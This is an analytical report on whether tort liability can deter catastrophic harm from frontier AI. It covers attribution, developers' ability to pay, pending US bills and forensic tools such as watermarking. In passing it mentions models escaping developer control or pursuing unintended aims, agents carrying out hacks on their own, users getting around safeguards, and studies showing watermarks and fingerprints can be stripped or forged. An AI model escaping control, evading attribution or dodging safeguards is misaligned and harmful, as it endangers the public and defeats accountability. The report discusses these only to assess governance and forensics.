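# Can liability deter catastrophic AI harm? Tracing the harm to a developer and the developer's ability to pay

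## What must be true for liability to make AI developers careful?

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one causes to others. For example, a driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist owes the cyclist money. Most such duties fall under tort law, which covers nearly all private lawsuits except those over broken contracts. Some legal scholars, and at times the developers themselves, favour using liability to govern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. They reason that a company that expects to pay for a disaster will spend money to prevent one.

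An AI model could cause a catastrophe by helping someone shut down a city's power grid or make a biological weapon, or by pursuing an aim that neither its developer nor its user intended. The losses could run to hundreds of billions of dollars, and several companies may have contributed to the software. Liability can make a developer careful about such harms only if somebody can trace the harm to the developer and the developer can pay for it.

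### What a plaintiff has to show

In a tort case, the injured party (the plaintiff) sues, and no prosecutor takes part. The plaintiff must prove every element of the wrong against the defendant (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*). A plaintiff who fails to prove even one element collects nothing.

What a plaintiff must prove depends on the liability rule. Under *negligence*, a defendant pays for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, a defendant pays for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell observed in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives, and decide most other cases on negligence.

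The choice of liability rule matters a good deal for AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil describes a developer that does all the customary safety training and testing before it releases a model. A user then gets around the safeguards and runs an enormous internet scam. Under negligence, the developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Weil proposes that courts treat frontier AI as they treat dynamite and pet tigers, which would make the developer pay anyway. But Weil thought negligence was the only route to liability clearly open under existing law.

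Negligence also leaves out whether the developer should have built or released the model at all, which may matter more than any safety test. Weil compares this to a case where a driver hits someone with a large SUV. The court would ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. In Shavell's analysis, people who take due care under negligence pay nothing for the accidents that still happen, so they do too much of the risky activity. Strict liability corrects this and is easier for a court to apply, because the court has to measure only the harm. Under negligence, the court must also work out how much care was worth taking, and nobody has settled that for frontier AI.

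A plaintiff who wins receives *compensatory damages*, a sum meant to cover the loss. Under strict liability, defendants have the right incentive to take care when damages equal the harm. They take too little care if damages are smaller and too much if damages are larger.

Under either rule, the defendant pays only for harm it caused. Courts first ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. In Shavell's example, a surgeon who botches an operation owes nothing if the patient would have died even with a careful surgeon. Where the evidence is uncertain, courts have traditionally made a defendant pay only if the probability that it caused the harm exceeds 50%. A developer that can count on that probability staying at 40% therefore expects to pay nothing, rather than 40% of the damages. Courts also let a defendant off if its link to the harm is freakish or coincidental,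 a limit called *proximate cause*. In one well-known case, a tree fell on a speeding bus, and the bus company was not liable even though a slower bus would have been somewhere else when the tree fell.

### The deterrence chain

The case for liability has to rest largely on deterrence, because insurance can also compensate victims, and more cheaply. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives through the liability system.

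Liability deters carelessness by giving a developer reason to weigh the cost of precautions against the damages they would prevent. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $20 million, and a $5 million round of testing would halve that chance. A developer that must pay for whatever harm occurs would run the tests, because they would save it $10 million in expected damages. It would skip another $5 million round that lowered the chance only from 0.5% to 0.4%, because that would save only $2 million. In general, the developer picks the level of spending on care, x, that minimizes x + p(x)h, where p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending and h is the harm. This sum is also the total cost to society, so the level of care that is best for the developer is also best for society.

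In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an AXRP podcast interview, Weil says the key advantage of liability over rules is that the government doesn't need to know which steps would make an AI system safe. The companies, which have most of the expertise, have to work that out, including which tests to run.

A real company will behave this way only if several things happen. Someone must notice the harm and trace it to a particular developer. A plaintiff must prove the case in court, and the developer must then pay. The developer must also have foreseen all of this before release.

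Older industries show how these conditions can fail. People who breathe an odourless carcinogen may not know that anything is wrong, and pollution is often hard to trace to its source. Even when victims know who harmed them, they sue only if it is worth their while. If a million people lose $40 each, the total loss is $40 million, but no single victim has a reason to hire a lawyer. A class action, in which many victims sue together, can sometimes solve this problem. A company of any size can also cause more harm than it can afford to pay for.

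Liability can prevent a catastrophe only if developers anticipate the judgment and take more care beforehand. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) explains that economists' proofs that liability produces the right amount of care assume uninsured, perfectly rational and fully informed actors, no market failures, and courts that work as intended. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company and so has a stake in the subject, finds that the frontier AI industry falls well short of these conditions. Overconfident founders and competition for market share can both lead a company to give less weight to a distant lawsuit, even if it could pay the damages.

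Weil argues on AXRP that juries can misjudge individual cases without weakening the incentive to be careful, as long as their errors don't consistently favor one side, because a developer responds to what it expects to pay on average. But failures to trace a harm to a developer or collect the damages can only lower that average.

### How much of the harm reaches the developer

The size of the shortfall follows from a model in Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A company there does not minimise x + p(x)h. It minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, A), where q is the chance that it faces a suit for the harm and A is its assets (Shavell writes y). The term min(h, A) means whichever of the two is smaller, since a court can award the full harm but can collect no more than the company has. Divide what the company expects to pay, p(x) × q × min(h, A), by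 the harm that society expects, p(x) × h. The accident probability cancels, which leaves the share of expected harm that the developer bears:

q × min(h, A) / h

For AI, it helps to read q a little more broadly than Shavell does, as the chance of successful *attribution*. Attribution means showing, to the standard a court requires, which model, and so which developer, contributed to a harm. It involves noticing the harm, tracing it and proving the link. If the chances of these steps were 90%, 60% and 55%, each given success in the steps before, q would be about 0.3. A stands for reachable assets, meaning those a court could get at.

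To illustrate with round numbers, if q = 0.3 and an accident causes $1 trillion in harm, a developer with $150 billion in reachable assets expects to pay 0.3 × $150 billion = $45 billion, or 4.5% of the harm.

| Case, for a harm of $1 trillion | q | A | Expected payment per accident | Share of harm borne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution certain, assets sufficient | 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 100% |
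| Attribution uncertain, assets sufficient | 0.3 | $1 trillion | $300 billion | 30% |
| Attribution certain, assets short | 1 | $150 billion | $150 billion | 15% |
| Attribution uncertain, assets short | 0.3 | $150 billion | $45 billion | 4.5% |

If there is a 30% chance of tracing the harm to the developer, and the developer can pay for only 15% of it, the developer's expected payment is 4.5% of the harm. A precaution that cut the chance of this accident by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $1 billion to society but only $45 million to the developer, so a developer with limited assets would pass up many precautions worth taking. Perfect forensic tools would raise the expected payment only to 15% of the harm, because the developer still couldn't pay the rest. The percentage also falls as the harm grows, because the developer would already be paying as much as it could. At $2 trillion of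 harm, it would be 2.25%.

A developer's limited ability to pay also undermines a standard remedy for wrongdoers sometimes escaping liability. Shavell's 2005 survey explains that if wrongdoers are held liable only with probability q, courts can restore the incentive to take care by multiplying damages by 1/q in the cases they do catch. With q at 0.3, a $10 billion harm would bring an award of about $33 billion. A developer with $150 billion could pay it, so its expected payment would equal the $10 billion harm. A $1 trillion harm would bring an award of about $3.3 trillion, but the developer could still pay only $150 billion, so its expected payment would stay at 4.5% of the harm. On these numbers, the multiplier fully restores the incentive only for harms up to $45 billion.

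The formula fits strict liability best, because under negligence a developer that a court finds careful pays nothing, even if the harm is traced to it with certainty. The formula also treats q and A as fixed, but a trillion-dollar disaster might prompt a far more thorough investigation (raising q) and wreck the developer's share price and ability to raise money (lowering A). Finally, developers have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including their customers, their reputations and their own lives. The 4.5% measures only how much liability adds to those reasons, so it does not predict how careful a developer will be.

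### When to rely on liability

The law can also control a danger through regulation, which sets safety requirements in advance. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

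Liability usually makes better use of knowledge than regulation, because a company understands its own activity better than a regulator does. It also tends to be less expensive to run, since a liability system spends money only when harm occurs, while inspectors have to visit firms that never hurt anyone. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for the harm or might escape suit, because a safety requirement binds the company however little money it has and whether or not anyone could later prove what it did. Shavell thought that practice broadly followed this logic. The law leaves ordinary accidents mostly to tort and directly constrains many activities that endanger health or the environment, where harm is often widely spread and hard to trace.

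In the 1983 model, the regulator cannot tell one company's risk from another's, so it sets a single standard, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Companies know their own risks, but they have less incentive to act on that knowledge when the chance of being sued (q) is below 1 or their assets (A) are too small to cover the harm. Liability alone is best only if suit is certain and every company can pay for the worst harm it could cause. If the incentive is moderately weakened, the best policy is to use both liability and regulation. The regulator can then set a somewhat lower standard than it otherwise would, because the prospect of damages leads the more dangerous companies to take more care than the standard requires. If either q or A is low enough, no company takes more care than required, so regulation alone does as well as the two together.

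How low is low enough depends on how much the companies differ, but the model implies a rough test. Liability is sure to add something to a well-chosen standard if q × A, the most a company can expect to lose in an accident, exceeds the harm that an average company's accident would do. With the figures above, q × A is $45 billion, which exceeds the harm from most accidents that have reached a court but may not exceed the harm from the catastrophes at issue here.

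Shavell's considerations conflict unusually sharply for frontier AI. Trillion-dollar harms of uncertain origin strongly favor regulation. But the regulator in Shavell's model knows the range of possible harms and how care would affect them, and Weil doubts that any real regulator knows this about frontier AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?* Weil argues that no set of rules could ensure safety, short of a ban on models above some level of capability. If that is right, the weakness of regulation is a reason to want liability to work, but it does not raise q or A. Developers know more than regulators about the risks, but this protects the public only to the extent that developers have a reason to use what they know.

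Any plan to govern AI mainly through lawsuits therefore assumes a high q and a large A. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, James Dewar describes a method for dealing with such assumptions, which has military origins and which he and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND. A *load-bearing assumption* is one whose failure would force planners to change the plan. A *signpost* is an observable event or measure that shows whether such an assumption is failing or holding. Dewar's example is a dinner on a restaurant patio, which depends on good weather. A forecast of rain that morning is the signpost, and it comes early enough to book a table indoors. For liability, the load-bearing assumptions are that harm can be traced to a developer and that the developer can pay for it. The useful signposts are those that appear before a catastrophe, such as court rulings on causation or the gap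 between a developer's assets and the harm it could do.

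## Which AI laws and proposals depend on these assumptions?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the safety of frontier AI. All three laws require developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents, but mostly leave ordinary tort law to determine who pays after a disaster. Several proposals would make developers pay for a catastrophe even if they were careful, or make it easier to sue them. Other bills would limit how much a developer could owe. The proposals differ in how much they depend on being able to trace the harm to a developer and on the developer having enough money to pay for it.

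### Strict liability for catastrophes

Weil's framework would give lawsuits the largest role. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (Berkman Klein Center, 2026) lists its three parts: strict liability, compulsory insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages (awards beyond the victim's loss) for risks too large to insure. Developers and the companies that deploy their models would owe damages to anyone their systems injured.

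The framework explicitly depends on tracing harm to a developer. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) compares AI with climate change. Economists can roughly estimate the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station, so a tax works better than lawsuits. Weil expects the reverse for AI. A tax would be hard to set because nobody can say how much a given training decision adds to the risk, but the harms should be more concentrated and easier to trace to particular systems and companies. That may well be right, but an AI harm could be far easier to trace than a flood and still fall short of the 50% probability that courts traditionally require.

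Weil does not assume that developers can pay for the worst harms. A large enough award would bankrupt the company, and an extreme disaster might leave no working courts to enforce the award. Weil proposes an insurance rule and punitive damages to address this problem. Under the insurance rule, a developer could not deploy a dangerous model unless an insurer sold it an affordable policy or its investors put up enough capital to cover the risk. Weil concedes that this rule is partly regulation.

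The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has turned strict liability into a bill that any US state could adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, would apply when an AI model causes any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
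- more than $1 billion in property damage

Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or accumulate over twelve months, and property damage is also totaled over twelve months. Only frontier developers would be liable. The bill defines them as companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, and that control a model capable of such harm. Anyone who suffered the harm could sue, alone or in a class action. The state's attorney general could also seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if critical infrastructure was disrupted.

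Under the ARCH Act, a plaintiff would not need to prove carelessness or a defect, and a developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own. The main reason for this, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), is that victims cannot see the design and safety choices made inside a lab. But the plaintiff would still have to prove causation, and the developer also holds much of the evidence about what the model did. The Act does not require developers to keep that evidence. A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would do more to help trace harm to a developer. According to Representative Ted Lieu's office, it would require companies to preserve forensic records, including model weights and logs of what their systems did.

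The ARCH Act extends liability back along what it calls the chain of development. Suppose one company trains a base model, a second gives it major new capabilities, and the resulting model helps someone cause a disaster. If both companies are frontier developers, both are liable, and their liability is *joint and several*, so the victims could collect the full damages from either one. The company that paid could then recover a share from the other. This helps victims when only one of the developers can afford to pay.

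A firm that adapts a model but has never done a 10^26 FLOP training run is exempt from liability under the Act, as are cloud providers, universities and ordinary users. The institute wants to stop large developers from using contracts to shift liability onto smaller firms that cannot test or fix the model. But the exemption also prevents victims from recovering money from those firms under the Act, though they could still sue them under other laws.

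The bill also covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For five years, a developer that released one would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by the model or anything derived from it. Tracing the harm would be hard after an attack with a heavily modified model, because someone would have to show which release the attacker started from.

The ARCH Act depends even more on the developer's ability to pay, because it requires neither insurance nor minimum assets. The institute's summary describes harms that no victim, deployer or insurer could absorb. Developers would therefore have to pay, and they could probably cover a disaster near the $1 billion threshold but not one of $1 trillion.

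### Bills in Congress

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in 2025. It would treat AI systems as products, as the European Union's revised product liability rules do, and would cover everyday harms as well as catastrophes. Individuals, classes of victims and attorneys general could sue a developer in federal court for physical, financial, reputational or psychological harm. Hawley's office says in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* that one aim is to encourage developers to put safe design ahead of a rush to market.

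A plaintiff could base a claim on careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous, for which the developer would be strictly liable. Every claim also requires proof that the developer's failing was a proximate cause of the harm. The bill makes a defect easier to prove by letting a court infer one without knowing exactly what went wrong, if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and other causes do not fully explain it.

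A plaintiff who blames the design must usually also show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This could be a serious obstacle in cases of catastrophic harm. If a highly capable model escapes its developer's control and nobody yet knows how to build a safe one, the plaintiff may have no better design to point to. The bill waives this requirement only for designs that are "manifestly unreasonable".

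Unlike the ARCH Act, the AI LEAD Act has a provision for developers that cannot pay. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim can hold the deployer liable in its place. For example, a bank that uses an AI agent to handle payments could owe whatever the agent's insolvent developer would have owed. The bank could seek reimbursement from the developer but might recover little. The rule would give deployers a reason to choose developers that are financially sound or insured. It would help victims much less after a trillion-dollar disaster, because most deployers have less money than the developer.

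The bill also allows for slow investigations by giving victims four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, and those that didn't could not deploy their systems there, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. An agent makes it easier to start a lawsuit against a foreign company but does not give victims access to the company's assets.

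In autumn 2026, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It would make the developers and operators of agents liable for hacking under both criminal and civil law, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Its supporters make the standard argument that liability deters harm, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The bill depends most on the assumption that harm can be traced, since someone has to link an intrusion to a particular agent. The developer's ability to pay could matter less if the criminal penalties include prison for the people in charge, but prosecutors must meet a higher standard of proof than civil plaintiffs.

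The other proposal is the CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a draft in October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue. A third party is someone outside the deal between the developer and its customer, such as a hospital whose systems a customer's agent takes offline. Most victims of a catastrophe would be third parties. A clearer right to sue would remove one obstacle for them, but they would still have to identify the agent, and the developer would still need enough money to pay damages.

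Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a broader bill. They have discussed a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the terms under discussion would also let the government block the release of some models and would have federal law override state AI laws. The senators had not published any text when these terms became public in September. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news feed, later relayed a Punchbowl report that the senators had been close to an agreement before disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold.

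The effect of a "duty of care," a phrase from negligence law, depends heavily on who could enforce it. If only a federal agency could, it could act before anyone was hurt, without tracing a harm or collecting damages. If victims could sue for a breach, they would have to prove that the developer caused their harm, and the developer would have to be able to pay. The override of state law could matter even more, because tort law is mostly state law. If Congress displaced state tort claims along with state AI statutes, victims could lose their main route to court. Whether tort claims would survive is also a question for a draft that Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, which would suspend certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

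Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. They plan bills on independent testing and consumer protection, and may also clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm, according to a Reuters report relayed in EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The report names no specific bill. Any bill the current Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

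### State laws and liability shields

State legislatures have so far preferred requiring disclosure to making developers pay damages. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and let the attorney general sue those that did not. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI called the bill's rules reasonable but argued that developers should also be strictly liable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not include SB 1047's general duty of reasonable care.

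New York followed with a similar law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the shared template as effectively a national standard. Illinois went furthest, requiring an independent auditor to check each developer's compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

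These laws hardly depend on tracing harm to a developer or on the developer's ability to pay. The Illinois attorney general can fine a developer for breaking the rules even if nobody has been hurt, and any frontier developer could afford the fine. But the fines are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The computing power to train a single frontier model can cost more than $100 million. For larger sums, the public still relies on tort law, though plaintiffs can compare a developer's conduct with its published safety plan.

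Illinois also considered a bill that would have removed liability for many catastrophes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), known as SB 3444, defined a "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable for such a harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before releasing the model. A developer could also meet the publication conditions by agreeing to follow certain EU safety requirements or to let a federal agency evaluate its models.

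SB 3444's thresholds of 100 deaths, $1 billion and 10^26 operations are almost the same as the ARCH Act's, but the bill would have ended most liability at about the level of harm where the ARCH Act makes it strict. If an AI agent carried out a cyberattack on its own and caused $900 million in damage, the victims could sue the developer for negligence, but at $1.1 billion a careless developer that had met the bill's conditions would owe nothing. Plaintiffs could still try to prove recklessness, but Weil thinks they are unlikely to succeed in most cases of AI harm. Above the thresholds, the developer would therefore usually owe nothing, even if the harm could be traced to it with certainty and it could pay in full.

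Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass, and it went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May without having reached the House (BillTrack50, 2026). In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed the RISE Act, a narrower liability shield for developers whose tools are used by licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers. PYMNTS quotes Lummis as saying that current liability rules are a barrier to innovation even when professionals use the tools responsibly. Her bill is aimed more at disputes such as medical malpractice than at catastrophes.

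### What the developers have supported

OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April 2026 (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). A month later, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer said of the bill's liability shield, "We do not support the liability safe harbor," in testimony to the Illinois Senate (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). Niedermeyer said OpenAI had backed the bill because it helped align state rules with emerging national standards, and that people had mistaken its silence on the shield for support. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315. Opposing the shield leaves negligence law as it is and does not amount to supporting strict liability.

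In the 2024 debate over SB 1047, Anthropic asked California lawmakers to cut back pre-harm enforcement and focus on companies' liability for catastrophes they actually caused. The draft federal bill it circulated in 2026 emphasises prevention instead. According to the summary of the leaked text in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would examine developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. The government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent, and large enough to cost over $1 billion or to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people.

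The dollar and casualty figures in these provisions determine when the government may step in, not what a victim could collect. The draft would also override some state AI laws, which could affect liability if the final wording covered tort claims. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the bill after safety advocates objected (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Obernolte and Trahan, and could make dangerous models harder to stop than they are today.

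### Centrepiece or gap-filler?

Supporters of liability disagree about how large a role it should play. In the online publication Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until the government sets up meaningful regulation. Weil replied that tort law should be the main policy, with other policies covering what it misses.

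According to Weil, the three doubt that tort law can deal adequately with very large harms. They also worry that courts will adapt too slowly to a fast-moving technology, that some developers will irrationally press ahead whatever the legal risk, and that strict liability would hold back innovation.

Weil accepts that the first point describes existing law, and proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Legislation could address the slowness of courts by telling developers in advance what they would owe. Weil relies on insurers to deal with reckless or overconfident developers, since insurers would be more cautious and would charge for the risk as soon as a model was deployed.

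Weil argues that strict liability discourages an innovative project only when its risks exceed its benefits. If developers cannot capture all the benefits of their work, the government can subsidise it directly instead of letting them impose risks on others. Regulation would hold back at least as much innovation for the same gain in safety, because some rules would be too strict and others too lax. Regulation is also better at enforcing known precautions than at getting companies to look for new ones. A developer that expects to pay for every accident has a reason to keep looking, and Weil notes that opponents of strict liability concede this advantage.

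The two sides also disagree about the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of US nuclear power companies and requires them to insure up to the cap. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest it as a possible model for AI. Weil thinks it suits an industry that regulators know how to make safe, but that a cap for AI would weaken the incentive to avoid the worst disasters.

Weil acknowledges many limits to tort law. It works poorly if the catastrophe isn't preceded by a smaller accident whose damages the developer could pay, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do little to prevent large ones. It reaches foreign developers only if their courts cooperate, and developers may be unable to stop a hostile state from stealing their models. A developer can also contribute to a harm without being legally responsible for it. Suppose Meta releases a model openly, Chinese companies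 learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that causes a disaster. A court would not hold Meta liable, even though its release contributed. The ARCH Act's five-year rule would not help, because OpenAI's system did not derive from Meta's.

Weil has good answers on innovation and slow courts, but those answers do not make a harm easier to trace. For very large harms, Weil's solution now depends on smaller accidents giving warning and on insurers or investors covering the risk, rather than on the developer being able to pay for the catastrophe itself. The gap-filler view relies less on liability, because lawsuits would mainly have to deal with harms that a developer can pay for, and more on regulators, who would have to know which precautions to require. It also assumes that strong regulation will come. The states mainly require disclosure and audits, and Congress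 is still negotiating, so tort law has a very large gap to fill.

| Proposal | Who pays, and for what | Status in December 2026 | What it leans on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's framework | Developers and deployers, for harm they cause and for risks too large to insure | Academic proposal | Tracing, plus warning accidents and willing insurers |
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers, for catastrophes above set thresholds | Model bill for states | The developer's ability to pay |
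| AI LEAD Act | Developers, or deployers if the developer cannot pay, for careless or defective products | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 | Tracing, including proof of a design failure |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators of AI agents, for hacking | Introduced in autumn 2026 | Tracing an attack to an agent |
| CLAIM Act | Developers, for harm their agents do to third parties | Released as a draft in October 2026 | Both tracing and ability to pay |
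| Senate duty of care | Developers of the most advanced models; remedy undecided | Under negotiation | Both if victims can sue, neither if only an agency can |
| California SB 53 and Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, through fines for breaking safety rules | Enacted | Neither; they rely on disclosure, and in Illinois on audits |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Nobody, for most critical harms, if the developer met the conditions | Stalled in the state Senate in May 2026 | Neither; it relies on published safety plans |
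| Anthropic's draft bill | Government could block a model that posed an imminent danger | Anthropic promised revisions in October 2026 | Evaluators spotting the danger in time |

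## Can a harm be traced to the model that caused it?

Under any liability rule, someone has to connect the harm to a model and its developer. That takes five steps: noticing the harm, learning that an AI system was involved, identifying the model, identifying its version and who controlled it, and showing that the model made a difference. The chance of completing all five is the q in Shavell's model.

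Recent lawsuits over chatbots suggest that identifying a model is easy when the developer runs it and keeps the conversations. The plaintiffs' hardest task is then to show that the model affected the outcome. If someone has modified an open-weight model and run it privately, an investigation can fail before it identifies the model.

### Noticing the harm and the AI behind it

A blackout in a large city is obvious right away, but a company may not notice for months that someone has stolen its data, and an engineered outbreak may look natural at first. Even when the harm is obvious, AI's role in it may not be. For example, malicious code does much the same damage whether a person or a model wrote it.

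The evidence is often on somebody's device. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. Police examined his devices, but his family said they received no information for three months, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). His father said the family had never worried about his use of ChatGPT.

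After a cyberattack, the AI company may know more than the victim about how AI was used. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had detected a spying campaign in which hackers used its coding tool against about thirty organisations. It banned the accounts and notified victims. An organisation that can see only its own network might never have learned that AI was involved. The developer is therefore both the best witness and a possible defendant. State laws that require developers to report serious incidents help only when the developer knows about the incident.

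### Identifying the model

If the developer hosted the model, the simplest evidence is its log of what users asked and what the model answered. Without the log, investigators can look for a *watermark*, a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes one such method. Before the model picks each word, the software uses the previous word and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into green and red words, and then favours the green ones. Anyone with the key can repeat the division and count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a 200-word text by a human would have about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 150 would be 7 standard deviations above average, which would happen by chance less than once in a trillion texts. But if someone paraphrased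 the text and left only 110 green words, about 9% of human texts would have at least as many.

Watermarks work well when nobody tries to remove them, but they are much less reliable against an attacker. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) tested Google's watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no loss of quality. However, *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang et al., 2023) proved that, under fairly broad assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without noticeably damaging the text. A forged watermark could also lead a court to the wrong developer, and *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) found that an attacker could forge one for less than $50.

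Many catastrophic harms would also leave no text to test for a watermark. If an attacker follows a model's instructions for making a pathogen, investigators may find the pathogen but not the instructions, which may stay on a private computer. With an open-weight model, the user can often switch the watermark off, because it is usually added by the software that picks the words rather than built into the model's weights.

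*Fingerprinting* is an alternative that can work on open-weight models. The developer trains the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, and investigators later put that question to a suspect copy. Fingerprints can survive some further training, but Nasery and colleagues defeated ten recent fingerprinting methods while keeping the models useful (*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, 2025). Investigators also need access to a copy of the model, so they must first find the attacker's computer.

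### Identifying the version and who controlled it

The model's version matters because developers often change their models and safeguards, and a plaintiff usually has to show what was wrong with the version that caused the harm. A developer's servers can record which version produced a response and which account requested it. Account records may also include a name, a payment card and an IP address, although a careful criminal would use a stolen account or false details.

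These records may be deleted before anyone investigates. In 2025, OpenAI's normal policy was to delete logs after 30 days for companies that built on its models, and some of these customers could arrange for it to keep none. An investigation that starts six months after an attack could find no logs.

If another company hosts an open-weight model, it may run a version that differs from the developer's release under the same name. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 produced output statistically different from that of the weights Meta had released. If one of those services caused harm, a court would need to know whether the fault lay in Meta's release or in the host's changes.

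The law on who is liable can be as unclear as the evidence. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled.

| What someone must establish | Model served by its developer | Open-weight model, modified and run privately |
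|---|---|---|
| AI was involved | The developer can search its logs or report a suspicious account | Investigators need a seized computer, a witness or a confession |
| Which model | The logs name it | A fingerprint may identify it, if investigators obtain a copy |
| Which version, and who controlled it | Server and account records, if the developer kept them | The user's own files, if they survive |
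| The model made a difference | Experts can study the conversation and replay it on the same version | Experts can do this only if the copy and the prompts survive |

### Showing that the model made a difference

A complete log shows what a model did, but a court also asks what would have happened without it. Suppose that 10% of would-be attackers would succeed without a model's help and 15% succeed with it. Of every 15 who succeed with its help, 10 would have succeeded anyway. The chance that the model made the difference in any one attack is therefore 5/15, or about 33%. In general, if p₀ is the chance of success without the model and p₁ the chance with it, the probability is:

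1 − p₀/p₁

This assumes that the model's help never makes an attacker fail. A court that requires a probability above 50% that the model caused the harm would reject the claim, even though the model had increased the number of successful attacks by half. The claim would meet that standard only if the model more than doubled the chance of success. Some courts reason this way about toxic chemicals when they ask whether exposure at least doubled the risk of a disease.

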